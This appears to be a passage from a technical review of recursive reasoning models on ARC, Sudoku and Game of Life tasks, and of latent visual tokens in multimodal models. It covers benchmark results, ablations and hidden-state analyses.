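BDH-CQ stores what it learns from the demonstrations in its recurrent memory, then processes the query with fixed weights and no task embedding. Pathway keeps the update rules private, so the model's answers are the only evidence of what it has learned.

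BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks (29.5%) within two attempts, at a calculated cost of $0.0007 per task. Pathway's researchers trained it with different amounts of latent computation so that they could choose the amount at test time. It solved 21% of tasks at low effort, 27% at medium and 29.5% at high. HRM, by contrast, gained very little on ARC when Wang and colleagues ran it for more segments at test time.

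Pathway (2026) names two people who reproduced the score: Richard Zhong, a researcher at New York University, and Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer. The company also lists Kaiser among its investors and advisers. Remigiusz Kinas audited the deployed system by sending it tasks and scoring its answers, and Pathway (2026) invites other researchers to do the same. These checks support the score, but they can't show whether training on similar public tasks helped the model reach it.

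The audit of a private system also has to check that the model gets information only from the grids. ConceptARC's task names reveal the concept behind each task, and the original test requests grouped tasks by concept. A second test replaced the names with meaningless labels and mixed the concepts. BDH-CQ got 374 of the 480 queries right in each test, with six correct answers becoming wrong and six wrong ones becoming right. It evidently doesn't depend on task labels, unlike TRM, whose score falls to zero without them.

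BDH-CQ solved all three queries on 95 ConceptARC tasks. Of the other 65, it got two queries right on 37, one on 15 and none on 13. With the same number of correct answers overall, it would have solved about 76 tasks in full if every query had the same independent chance of success, and about 125 if it always got either all three queries right or none. The actual result suggests that it often finds a rule that covers all three queries, but also often has a partial rule or makes mistakes in applying it.

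### Larger sizes, deeper nesting and combined operations

Pathway's researchers generated tasks in which they could change one feature at a time, to find out where BDH-CQ's rules stop working. BDH-CQ did well on several of these tests. It got all 96 outputs right when recolouring grids according to a code given only in the demonstrations. It was also tested at four sizes each on extending something up to a boundary and on copying, and got all 48 outputs right for each operation.

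Putting elements in order was much harder. Accuracy fell as sequences grew longer, and at length eight, 1 of 24 outputs was correct. On nested shapes, the model saw demonstrations with one to three frames and began to fail at a depth of five. The researchers then included one demonstration at the test size and compared the results with those from smaller demonstrations alone.

The table shows these results alongside those of other tests on generated tasks. The numbers refer to correct outputs or solved tasks, with two attempts allowed.

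| Test | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering eight elements | One demonstration at that length: 13 of 24 | Shorter demonstrations only: 0 of 24 |
| Shapes nested five deep | One demonstration at that depth: 24 of 24 | Shallower demonstrations only: 19 of 24 |
| Rotating a pattern | Alone: 72 of 72 | Combined with moving it: 72 of 72 |
| Reflecting a pattern | Alone: 72 of 72 | Combined with moving it: 47 of 72 |
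| Swapping two colours | Alone: 26 of 72 | Combined with moving the pattern: 0 of 72 |
| Shifting by the number of markers | Number appears in the demonstrations: 12 of 40 | Number doesn't appear: 0 of 120 |
| Choosing between two rules | Marker makes no difference: 40 of 40 | Marker decides the rule: 68 of 120 |
| Objects resting on one another | One resting on another: 32 of 40 | Chain of eight: 11 of 40 |

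The network probably failed on deeper nesting because it inferred too narrow a rule from the shallow examples. It could carry out the operation at that depth, since a single deeper demonstration removed the failures. But the difference is only five outputs, and chance would produce one this large about one time in twenty.

Chance can't explain the improvement in ordering. But the model still failed on 11 of 24 outputs when given a demonstration of the right length, so it probably also has trouble executing the rule on long sequences. A demonstration at the test size might also help simply by showing how large the output should be.

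The shifting test points more clearly to a missing rule. In this test, the number of markers in a grid gives the distance to move down. BDH-CQ solved none of the tasks whose number hadn't appeared in the demonstrations, even when the number lay between two that had. A solver that had learned the rule wouldn't need to have seen each number. BDH-CQ seems to match particular numbers with particular shifts, and does so unreliably, getting only 12 of 40 correct.

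Its results on stacked objects look more like faulty execution. As the chain grew from one supported object to three, five and eight, the share of solved tasks fell from 80% to 67.5%, 52.5% and 27.5%. Errors that build up from one dependent step to the next would produce this gradual decline. The longer chains also contain more objects, but the model solved all 40 tasks with three objects that moved independently, so having more objects isn't enough to cause failure, at least for small numbers. It also solved 38 of 40 tasks that required four operations in a row, so a longer sequence of operations isn't necessarily a problem.

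In the composition tests, a three-by-three pattern sits in the top left corner and a grey cell marks where it should go. BDH-CQ can rotate and move the pattern at once, so it can combine some operations. But it hadn't fully learned the colour swap, even alone. When tested on the swap alone, it got all 24 outputs right in the family of patterns where the colours always had the same layout, but only 1 of 24 in each of the two families with shuffled layouts. It had apparently learned a version of the swap that depended on the layout. It failed to combine this swap with a move, even in the family where the swap alone had worked.

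Some failures may happen before the model applies any rule. When BDH-CQ had to combine two panels, it solved 26 of 40 tasks with the panels in opposite corners and only 3 of 40 with the panels touching. Pathway's researchers suspect the model has difficulty separating the panels, but they haven't tested this directly. Each of these tests uses a single family of hand-designed puzzles, so the same operation could be easier or harder in other puzzles.

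### What training does to extrapolation

BDH-CQ's tests vary the demonstrations, while *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (September 2026) varies the training of recursive models like HRM and TRM. The paper introduces two sets of problems to measure whether these models still work beyond their training range.

In the arithmetic problems, the model receives the numbers in a calculation and the result, but not the operators. The notation puts each operator after the numbers it applies to, so "3 5 ? 2 ? = 16" has the solution "3 5 + 2 ×", or $(3 + 5) \times 2$. The longest problems have seven missing operators, which gives $4^7 = 16{,}384$ possible operator combinations. The models trained on results from 0 to 101, and the out-of-range test used results from 102 to 201. Both the in-range and out-of-range tests used combinations of numbers that hadn't appeared in training.

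The other set uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that all change together. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. The model receives a starting pattern and a number of steps $k$, and must produce the grid after $k$ steps. Some tests use new patterns, and others use patterns from training but ask for one, two, three or ten steps more than the model saw for that pattern.

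The researchers built a new 13.6-million-parameter model and compared it with HRM, TRM, URM and an ordinary transformer. It has the two hidden states of HRM but only one network. To keep errors from growing over many updates, it limits how much the low-level state $z_L$ can change at once. If $\tilde z_L$ is the proposed new state, then

$$r = \frac{\lVert \tilde z_L - z_L \rVert}{\lVert z_L \rVert}, \qquad z_L \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\left(z_L + \alpha \odot \frac{\tilde z_L - z_L}{\max(r/0.7,\ 1)}\right)$$

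Any change larger than 70% of the current state's length is scaled down to that limit. The learned gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, then sets how much of the change to apply, and $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the result. Together with other measures against instability, such as added noise, these steps made training much more predictable. Across three runs on the Game of Life, the standard deviation of out-of-range accuracy fell from 2.9 points to 0.13.

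| Test | Ordinary transformer | HRM | TRM | URM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in range | 78.5% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic, out of range | 7.5% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 28.5% | 71.2% |
| Game of Life, in range | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 55.4% | 66.1% |
| Game of Life, more steps or new patterns | 7.5% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 55.3% | 65.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two answers | 33.5% | 40.3% | 44.6% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

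On arithmetic, all the recursive models do well within the training range, but the new model solves nearly twice as many out-of-range problems as TRM, the next best. Much of its advantage depends on how much of the computation contributes to the gradient during training. The researchers varied this while keeping the computation that produces an answer the same. Each row below is a separate training run. The first two columns show the number of high-level state cycles and the number of low-level state updates within each cycle.

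| High-level cycles with gradient | Low-level updates with gradient | In range | Out of range, end of training | Out of range, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 99.5% | 7.9% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 99.6% | 8.8% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 99.3% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 96.3% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 89.1% | 59.9% | 60.9% |

The run with the best in-range score, 99.6%, never got more than 17.9% of the out-of-range problems right. In-range accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has learned a method that extends further. The run seems more likely to have lacked the rule than to have executed it badly, because another run with the same network and the same number of updates solved 71.2% of them. The weaker runs had probably learned regularities that hold only for results up to 101.

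The models could also have had trouble reading the new results. Every out-of-range result has three digits, but the only three-digit results in training were 100 and 101. Barrett and colleagues' network faced a similar problem with shades it had never seen. The unfamiliar numbers may account for some of the errors, although the model that solved 71.2% shows that they can be overcome.

Each gradient setting was trained only once, so the jump from 8.8% to 65.5% between three and four high-level cycles could be due partly to chance, especially as looped models trained on binary addition varied so much from run to run. The researchers also chose the setting for their final model by its out-of-range accuracy and didn't tune HRM, TRM and URM in the same way, so the 35-point lead over TRM is probably somewhat too large.

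In the Game of Life, the new model is almost as accurate outside the training range as inside it. In one run, its best checkpoint solved 66.0% of in-range problems and 65.9% of those that required ten more steps. CHARM's network, trained on each cellular-automaton rule at only one step count, almost never extended a rule to a different count. The new model had to learn only one rule, and it trained on that rule with many values of $k$.

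Still, the ten-step test is easier than it sounds. The limit applies to each pattern separately, so the model may have trained on other patterns for the same number of steps. Patterns on small grids can die out or start repeating early, and ten more steps may then change little or nothing.

Accuracy didn't fall as the number of steps increased, so the remaining failures don't look like errors that build up with each step. Running the model for longer doesn't fix them. In the same run, accuracy rose by about two points over the first few segments, peaked between the third and fifth, and stayed flat or fell slightly up to the 24th. TRM did just as badly within the training range, so its 7% isn't a failure to extrapolate.

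On ARC-AGI-1, the new model solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary transformer. The transformer makes a single pass through eight layers, while the new model uses about 48 times as much computation per answer, so the gap doesn't show how much recursion itself helps. The HRM and TRM figures exactly match their published scores, and neither percentage is possible if each of 400 tasks is marked solved or unsolved, so they probably don't come from the retrained models. All the models trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, and the ARC test doesn't separate larger or deeper queries from the rest. Giving the new model more segments than in training helped mainly on arithmetic and Sudoku, with limited gains on ARC.

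## Do the hidden states show stepwise reasoning or repeated guessing?

A recursive model can refine its answer over up to 16 segments, but the final score doesn't show how the model reached that answer. It might work towards the solution in useful steps, or it might settle on one complete answer after another until one happens to be right. To find out, researchers have tracked hidden states during a run, altered them, and retrained models so that the states behave differently. Nearly all of this work uses Sudoku, where every puzzle has the same rules.

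### Failing with one empty cell

The claim that HRM guesses comes from *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, which Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu released in January 2026. They studied an HRM that had trained on augmented versions of 1,000 very hard Sudokus and solved 55.0% of similar test puzzles. They then gave it very easy puzzles, made by blanking one row or one cell of a finished grid. HRM often found the answer in the first few segments but changed it to a wrong one as it continued. It kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. In rarer cases, it was wrong in every segment even though only one cell was missing. HRM can also change the digits it is given, because its architecture doesn't force it to copy them.

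HRM's one-step gradient assumes that a solved state stays where it is. Ren and Liu attribute HRM's failures on easy puzzles to its training on hard ones, which gives it little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid alone. When they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on hard ones rose to 59.9%.

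Anyone who knows the rules of Sudoku can fill in the last cell, so this is good evidence that HRM hadn't learned the rules in a form that works on any grid. It is weaker evidence that HRM was guessing, because a model that solved hard puzzles step by step could also fail on easy ones if they looked unlike anything in its training.

### Long plateaus and sudden solutions

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from one segment to the next, which looks like gradual refinement. But Ren and Liu found that on single puzzles the error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls to zero in about one step or never gets there. The average is smooth because the error falls to zero at different times on different puzzles.

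They also plotted the hidden states in the two dimensions that capture most of their variation, and sorted the runs into four kinds. In a trivial success, the state reaches the solution within a few segments. In a non-trivial success, it stays near one point for a while, then jumps away and solves the puzzle almost at once. In a trivial failure, it wanders or oscillates. In a non-trivial failure, it settles at a fixed point that gives a wrong answer.

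The plateaus are the main evidence for guessing. If each segment contributed a deduction or two, the error should fall as the cells fill in. The model might be ruling out possibilities internally before its output changes, but the plots are evidence against this because the state hardly moves during a plateau. However, a Sudoku state contains about 40,000 numbers, so two-dimensional plots can miss movement in other directions.

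Rodrigues and Kang reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, describing HRM as refining a solution iteratively. Freezing the high-level state $z_H$ early in the run lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, and freezing it later did less damage. Replacing an early $z_H$ with a later one from the same puzzle helped slightly, while inserting one from a different puzzle shifted the output towards that puzzle's digits. So the state carries a solution that improves over the run.

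These results are averages over many puzzles, though, and would look much the same if HRM solved each puzzle in one jump. Although the two studies draw different conclusions, neither shows HRM making a sequence of deductions on a single puzzle.

### Wrong answers that hold the model in place

Ren and Liu attribute the plateaus to false fixed points. In one non-trivial success, they found two attractors (states that draw nearby states towards them), one correct and one wrong. When they started HRM from various points around them, it moved towards whichever was closer. It solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it was near the correct attractor, but stayed near the wrong one for a long and unpredictable time, or for good.

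To see what makes a wrong state attractive, they counted the rule violations in the corresponding grid:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat y) = \sum_{u} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(\mathrm{count}(d,u) - 1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all the rows, columns and boxes, and $\mathrm{count}(d,u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. A row with three fives adds 2 to the total, and a valid grid scores zero. The wrong attractor was a shallow local minimum. On the direct path from there to the right answer, the number of violations rises a little and then falls to zero. A process that accepts only improvements would get stuck there.

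Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be minimising something like $\mathcal{E}$, but call it premature to say that it does. Rodrigues and Kang's probes don't settle the question. A simple classifier predicted from $z_H$, with 88.3% accuracy, whether a cell broke the row rule. But erasing the direction that the classifier used changed HRM's answers no more than erasing a random one, so there's no sign that HRM relies on the information in that form. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) removes the doubt by using a model in which every update is a step of gradient descent on a learned energy function.

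*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* (2026) finds that TRM also gets stuck at wrong answers. On Sudoku, it forms its first hypotheses early, and the later steps mostly stabilise them. The result depends on the starting point, and failed runs stop exploring.

### Do extra attempts count against reasoning?

If HRM gets stuck near wrong answers, more starting points should help. Ren and Liu added these in two ways. They relabelled the digits, for instance by swapping all the threes and sevens, to make nine equivalent versions of each puzzle. They also ran ten checkpoints saved at different times in the same training run. In both cases they took a majority vote among the runs where HRM's halting estimate had accepted the answer.

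| Attempts | Usual training | Easier puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

They take these gains as further support for guessing, because the number of attempts should matter less to someone who works through a problem deliberately. This inference is weak, because people often solve hard Sudokus by trying a digit, running into a contradiction and going back. Combining several runs also improves most machine-learning models, whatever they do internally.

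The guesses can't be blind either. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (Sapunov, 2026) reports that puzzles in this dataset have 17 to 24 given digits, so at least 57 cells are empty, and random digits would essentially never fill them correctly. The attempts also don't behave like independent draws. If each of nine attempts had a separate 55% chance of success, and HRM always identified a correct grid, it would solve 99.9% of the puzzles, but it solved 73.2%. Either HRM fails on some puzzles under almost any labelling, or it often accepts wrong grids.

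Sapunov offers some evidence of what the guesses are based on. In a related looped transformer, attention is spread widely at the first step, but by the tenth it forms blocks that match Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes. Some attention heads specialise in particular constraints, and these patterns are missing from a copy that failed to learn the task. The network therefore seems to use the rules, although Sapunov trained it on 3.8 million puzzles. When trained on only 1,000, it memorised them and solved 6% to 8% of new ones.

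HRM's gain from relabelling is stronger evidence that it hasn't grasped the rules than its gain from extra attempts alone. Swapping threes and sevens makes no difference to a solver that has grasped the rules, but HRM treats the result as a new puzzle, even after training on relabelled copies. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) offers an explanation based on TRM. The input enters the recursive update, so changing it can remove a wrong attractor, whereas changing the hidden state only moves the model among the same attractors.

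"Guessing" is therefore a fair description of how HRM searches. The model doesn't appear to detect when it is stuck, undo a bad choice or avoid an answer that has already failed. But the word is misleading as a description of how HRM produces each candidate answer.

### Updates as policy improvement

A different account sets aside whether the state settles and looks at what one update does to the answer. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, borrow the idea from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a set of probabilities over possible actions. In TRM, the actions are the tokens that could go in a cell. Let $\hat\pi$ be the probabilities before an update and $\pi^+$ the probabilities after it. The improvement score of token $a$, and a blend of the two policies with weight $w$, are

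$$A(a) = \log \pi^+(a) - \log \hat\pi(a), \qquad \pi_w(a) \propto \hat\pi(a)^{1-w}\, \pi^+(a)^{w}$$

If $y^*$ is the correct token and $L(w) = -\log \pi_w(y^*)$ is the error, then

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_w}[A(a)] - A(y^*)$$

Giving the update more weight reduces the error exactly when the correct token's improvement score is above the average. Suppose the correct colour is red, and an update raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the probability of every other colour. Red's score is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ and the other scores are negative, so the update reduces the error.

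The formula defines a helpful update, but it holds for any two sets of probabilities from any model, so it doesn't show that TRM's updates are helpful. The evidence comes from a change in training. TRM is normally trained to produce the finished grid in every segment. Asadulaev and colleagues instead gave it six successive targets, each a corrupted copy of the correct grid with fewer damaged cells than the one before. They compared ARC scores, allowing two answers per query and using the usual vote over 1,000 versions.

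| Model (7 million parameters) | Network passes per prediction | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, retrained | 336 | 40.4% | 3.3% |
| TRM, shortened | 48 | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Stepwise targets | 18 | 40.0% | 2.5% |

A network given a target for each step does about as well on ARC-AGI-1 with 18 passes as TRM does with 336 passes and no such targets. This shows that such a network can learn to improve its answer in stages, and that TRM doesn't need most of its passes to reach its score. It doesn't show that an ordinary TRM works in stages. The stages aren't steps in an argument either, because the program picks the damaged cells at random rather than in an order someone could work out. That may be why the method learned more slowly than TRM on Sudoku, where some cells depend on others, although it reached the same final score.

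### Training the model to settle in the right place

Ren and Liu treat attractors as traps, but they can also be the goal. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, argue that a recursive model generalises when its stable states correspond to correct solutions. They measure how settled a state $z$ is by the residual

$$\lVert f_\theta(z; x) - z \rVert$$

which is the size of the change that one more update would make for input $x$. Whether extra computation helps depends on the attractors. If none of them is correct, nothing helps. If correct and wrong ones coexist, new starting points help most, and longer runs help once the state is in the right region. A broad, correct attractor makes longer runs reliable.

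To get closer to that last case, they trained a TRM-style model from random starting states and added a little noise to each update.

| Model and test-time computation | Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| TRM-style baseline, 16 segments | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Random starts and noise in training, 16 segments | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same, 64 segments | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 64 segments and 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

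After this training, choosing the most settled of several runs usually works well. In plain TRM, it can work worse than taking the majority answer, because TRM also settles firmly on wrong grids.

Huang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that repeated updates do something other than memorise. An ordinary network with 42 separate blocks solved 93.8% of its training Sudokus but only 2.6% of new ones. A network that alternated two blocks to the same total depth solved 94.5% of the training puzzles and 32.6% of new ones. Longer runs with deep supervision, a second state and adaptive stopping raised the score on new puzzles to 84.8%. Networks can evidently fit the training puzzles about equally well yet learn very different things from them, and reusing the same blocks favours learning that applies to new puzzles.

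Other models are designed to converge. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents a 27-million-parameter model that stops when its state converges and solves 91.4% of the hard Sudokus. It soon needs only the minimum number of iterations, so a model that converges well may show fewer visible steps. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues interpret recursion as approximate inference over many possible trajectories, of which an ordinary run follows only one.

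These accounts mostly describe the same behaviour in different terms. Search, inference and settling into an equilibrium are all compatible with false fixed points and sudden solutions. The accounts differ more in the remedies they suggest than in their predictions about an existing HRM or TRM.

### What a simpler model keeps

Some of the machinery in these accounts turns out to be dispensable. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, remove TRM's separate answer state, its nested loops and its second kind of update. Their model, STRM, has one state $s$ and repeats one rule:

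$$s \leftarrow (1-a) \odot s + a \odot f_\theta(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(s) + x)$$

RMSNorm rescales the state, and $a$ contains a fixed rate for each of the state's 512 channels. A channel with rate 1 keeps only the network's latest output, while the slowest channels, with rate 1/49, average over many outputs. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the channels. It still uses deep supervision, learned halting and the shortened gradient.

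STRM still separates fast working memory from a slow answer, but as a range of speeds within one state. Its best checkpoint solved 92.1% of the Sudokus, compared with 88.3% for a retrained TRM. Without averaging, STRM fitted 99.3% of its training puzzles but solved only 55.0% of new ones. Using a single shared rate raised accuracy on new puzzles to 81.9%. Glass and colleagues conclude that the slow path works as regularisation.

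In a single run, with no noise or new starting point, STRM solved 85.1% of the Sudokus after 8 segments, 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64. This also complicates the idea that a model stays trapped unless it gets another guess. Glass and colleagues didn't track individual puzzles, so the late successes could be gradual repairs or escapes from wrong attractors.

In tests with the same data and training budget, the fixed-point models did less well. FPRM reached 71.1% and a later variant reached 73.6%. FPRM's published result of 94.2% required longer training and up to 35,000 network applications per puzzle, so convergence alone doesn't make a model accurate with moderate compute.

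### How much carries over to ARC

Unlike a Sudoku puzzle, an ARC query doesn't contain everything needed to check an answer. HRM and TRM learn each ARC task's rule in training, so even a perfect record of their hidden states during a query would show how they apply the rule, not how they infer it.

A wrong ARC answer can also be a consistent application of the wrong rule. The model can't check for this the way it could check a Sudoku grid by counting repeated digits, because it doesn't see the demonstrations alongside the query. This probably makes wrong attractors harder to recognise, and fits McGovern's finding that TRM's halting estimate is unreliable on evaluation queries. Long plateaus may also be less common, since TRM gets most of its ARC score at the first recursion step measured.

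Extra attempts also help on ARC. Models are usually scored by a vote over recoloured and rotated versions of each query, which is equivalent to relabelling Sudoku digits, so published ARC scores already include this benefit. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) adds randomness to the hidden updates and reports that sampling several trajectories improves ARC results when that vote is switched off. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) replaces part of TRM's network and gains 2 points on ARC-AGI-1, mainly because its candidate answers are more varied and more often include the correct grid. Huang and colleagues' training method also helped on Mini-ARC.

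There is little direct evidence about hidden states on ARC. Rodrigues and Kang probed an HRM that they had fine-tuned on part of ARC-AGI-2. Their classifiers used the final $z_H$ to predict whether a cell's colour had changed from the input (97.2% accuracy), whether the HRM had predicted the cell correctly (91.6%) and whether the cell lay on an object's boundary (82.0%). Many ARC tasks leave most cells unchanged, so some of these accuracies may be little higher than a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer, and *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* lists no such baseline for them.

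Rodrigues and Kang then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 strongest features raised the share of correctly coloured cells by 1.27 points, and removing 50 random ones raised it by 1.28. HRM's state evidently contains information about the grid, but these tests didn't find a part of it that represents the task's rule. Rodrigues and Kang left out the freezing and swapping experiments on ARC because its tasks differ too much for the results to be interpretable. They report that Miyanishi and Morimura disturbed the hidden states of HRM and TRM on ARC to measure how far the effects spread across the grid. Nobody appears to have followed individual ARC queries from segment to segment, as Ren and Liu did for Sudoku.

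## Do latent visual tokens help multimodal models on unfamiliar puzzles?

HRM and TRM learn from coloured grids alone, while a multimodal language model starts with broad training on images and text. But it normally has to reason in words, and some visual steps are hard to describe. For example, someone fitting two jigsaw pieces together pictures how the edges meet rather than describing them. Researchers hope that latent visual tokens, which the model produces between its words, will make such steps possible.

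Models with latent visual tokens often do somewhat better on photographs, but they usually stay about as accurate when researchers replace the tokens with noise. The few available results on abstract puzzles show little or no gain.

### Matching hidden states to part of an image

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces LVR, a model built on the open multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL divides an image into patches and turns each patch into an input vector in the same space as its word vectors. It normally produces only text, but LVR also learns to produce vectors like those for the image patches.

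Its training data contains 438,000 questions about images, each with a box around the region that matters. Suppose a question asks for the colour of a mug on a crowded desk. The box picks out the patches that show the mug, and their vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{T_v}$ become targets. The model processes the image and the question, then a marker that opens the latent stretch, the target vectors, a closing marker and the answer. At each latent position its last hidden state $h_t$ has to match a target, and after the closing marker it has to predict the words of the answer, $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

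$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{T_v}\sum_{t} \lVert h_t - v_t \rVert^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \log P(a_j \mid a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, h_1, \dots, h_{T_v})$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals.

A new question comes without a box, so the model has to produce the vectors itself. It generates text until it outputs the opening marker, then feeds each hidden state back in as the next input, as in Coconut. After a fixed number of steps (4, 8 or 16), it returns to text and writes its answer with access to the image, the question and the latent vectors.

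Li and colleagues used the fixed length as a workaround because the model often failed to stop when they tried a learned stopping signal. With that signal, its accuracy on V\*, a test of finding small details in photographs, fell from 81.7% to 39.8%. They further trained the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers and the use of the two markers but set no targets for the vectors.

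LVR's targets come from an image that the model can still access when it answers, so the latent tokens mostly repeat information it already has. This might help direct the model to the right part of a photograph, but it seems less useful for a puzzle that requires an image not in the input, such as a shape after a rotation.

### Helper images

*Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes its targets from helper images, which can show something new. The helper image for a maze is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows, and for a jigsaw it is a candidate piece beside the reference image. The paper's model, Mirage, averages the helper image's patch vectors into a few targets, usually four, and learns to produce hidden states that point in the same directions as those targets. A second stage drops the targets and trains only on the text, which leaves the latent vectors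 free to change.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mirage separately for each task, on 1,000 examples. On maze planning, a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 47% without latent tokens and 58% with them. A model trained to give only the answer scored 72% without them and 76% with them, so the benefit depends a lot on the baseline. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the model was given the finished helper image, as expected since that image marks the route, so the hard part is producing an equivalent of it internally.

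*Monet* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop a model from simply memorising the text that follows the latent tokens. In one training stage, the latent tokens can draw information from the helper image but the later text can't, so that information can reach the text only through the tokens. Training brings the hidden states behind key visual observations closer to those of a copy of the model that can access the helper image, and the correction passes only through the latent tokens. In the next stage, the model learns to produce similar tokens without a helper image. Monet's reinforcement learning also adjusts the latent vectors directly, whereas the usual method adjusts only the probabilities of words.

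Monet's training data is less varied than this design allows. About 119,000 of its 125,000 examples come from the dataset that LVR used, where the helper images are crops of the input image or copies of it with boxes drawn on them. *Mull-Tokens* (2025) describes a looser alternative, in which each latent token can stand for either a visual or a verbal concept.

### Replacing the tokens

A better score doesn't prove that the latent tokens caused it, because these models also get extra training data. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested the tokens directly in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* They took the latent vectors that LVR, Monet and two similar models, ILVR and LanteRn, produced before answering, and replaced them with vectors from a region of an unrelated image, random noise or zeros. In a further test, they ended the latent stretch as soon as it began, so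 that the model skipped it.

The table shows accuracy (in percent) on questions from VisCoT, the main training dataset for all of these models except ILVR. Two models appear twice, once after supervised training and once after reinforcement learning (RL). The last column shows accuracy with vectors computed from the correct region.

| Model | Own tokens | Unrelated region | Noise | Zeros | Skipped | Correct region |
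|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62 | 64 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 63 |
| LVR | 73 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| LanteRn, supervised | 78 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| LanteRn, RL | 83 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 83 |
| Monet, supervised | 76 | 75 | 71 | 41 | 78 | 77 |
| Monet, RL | 83 | 81 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 86 |

Most replacements of the latent vectors change accuracy by only a few points, and LVR does best with no latent tokens. The large exception is the supervised version of Monet, which falls from 76% to 41% when the vectors are replaced with zeros. But it reaches 78% when it skips the latent tokens, so it can't have needed the information in them. The zeros probably disrupt the model because they are unlike anything in its training.

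The same happened on other photographs. ILVR dropped from 63% to 46% on V\* when it skipped the latent tokens, but scored 65% when zeros replaced them. On GQA, a test of multi-step questions about photographs, the supervised Monet fell from 70.2% to between 33% and 42% when its latent tokens were removed or replaced with noise or zeros. It still scored 69.8% with vectors from an unrelated image, so on this test it needs vectors of the usual kind, but they don't have to come from the right picture.

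Viveiros and colleagues counted a model as relying on its tokens only if it did significantly better with them than with any replacement. None of the 18 model-benchmark pairs across VisCoT, V\* and BLINK (a set of visual perception tasks) met this criterion. The criterion is strict, and a small benefit could go unnoticed with 191 questions from V\* and 265 from BLINK. VisCoT, with 3,000 questions, provides stronger evidence. Even the vectors for the correct region added at most 4 points there, so poor-quality tokens can't be the whole explanation.

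All of these tests use photographs or material close to the training data. BabyVision, by contrast, tests visual reasoning and manipulation with synthetic pictures, and it is out-of-distribution for every model in the study. The second column shows how often each model produced any latent tokens on its own, and the remaining columns show accuracy in percent.

| Model | Questions with latent tokens | Own tokens | Skipped | Zeros | Noise | Unrelated region |
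|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 62.6% | 34.8 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| LVR | 100% | 20.0 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| LanteRn, supervised | 31.9% | 20.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| LanteRn, RL | 100% | 21.5 | 22.2 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| Monet, supervised | 82.6% | 36.3 | 30.4 | 29.6 | 29.1 | 31.1 |
| Monet, RL | 57.8% | 34.8 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 33.3 | 28.9 |

Only Monet scores higher with its own tokens than with every replacement. Judging by the percentages, the set probably has about 135 questions, so the supervised version's 5-point lead would be about seven questions. LVR's own tokens seem to lower its score, since every replacement raises it by at least 10 points.

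BabyVision isn't a clean test of latent visual tokens, because four of the six checkpoints often answered without producing any. With its own tokens, each model also scored below the 38.5% that a program would get by always choosing the most common option.

### Why the answers don't depend on the tokens

Viveiros and colleagues suspected the training data, because a crop gives the model nothing it can't get from the full image. They retrained LanteRn with meaningless placeholders instead of latent vectors. The retrained model scored 79% on new questions of the same type, the same as a version trained and tested with the correct vectors.

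They then covered the relevant region of each input image, so that only the latent vectors contained the information needed. A LanteRn model trained this way scored 75% with the correct vectors and about 60% with any replacement. A model with this design can therefore use its latent tokens, but training has to make them necessary.

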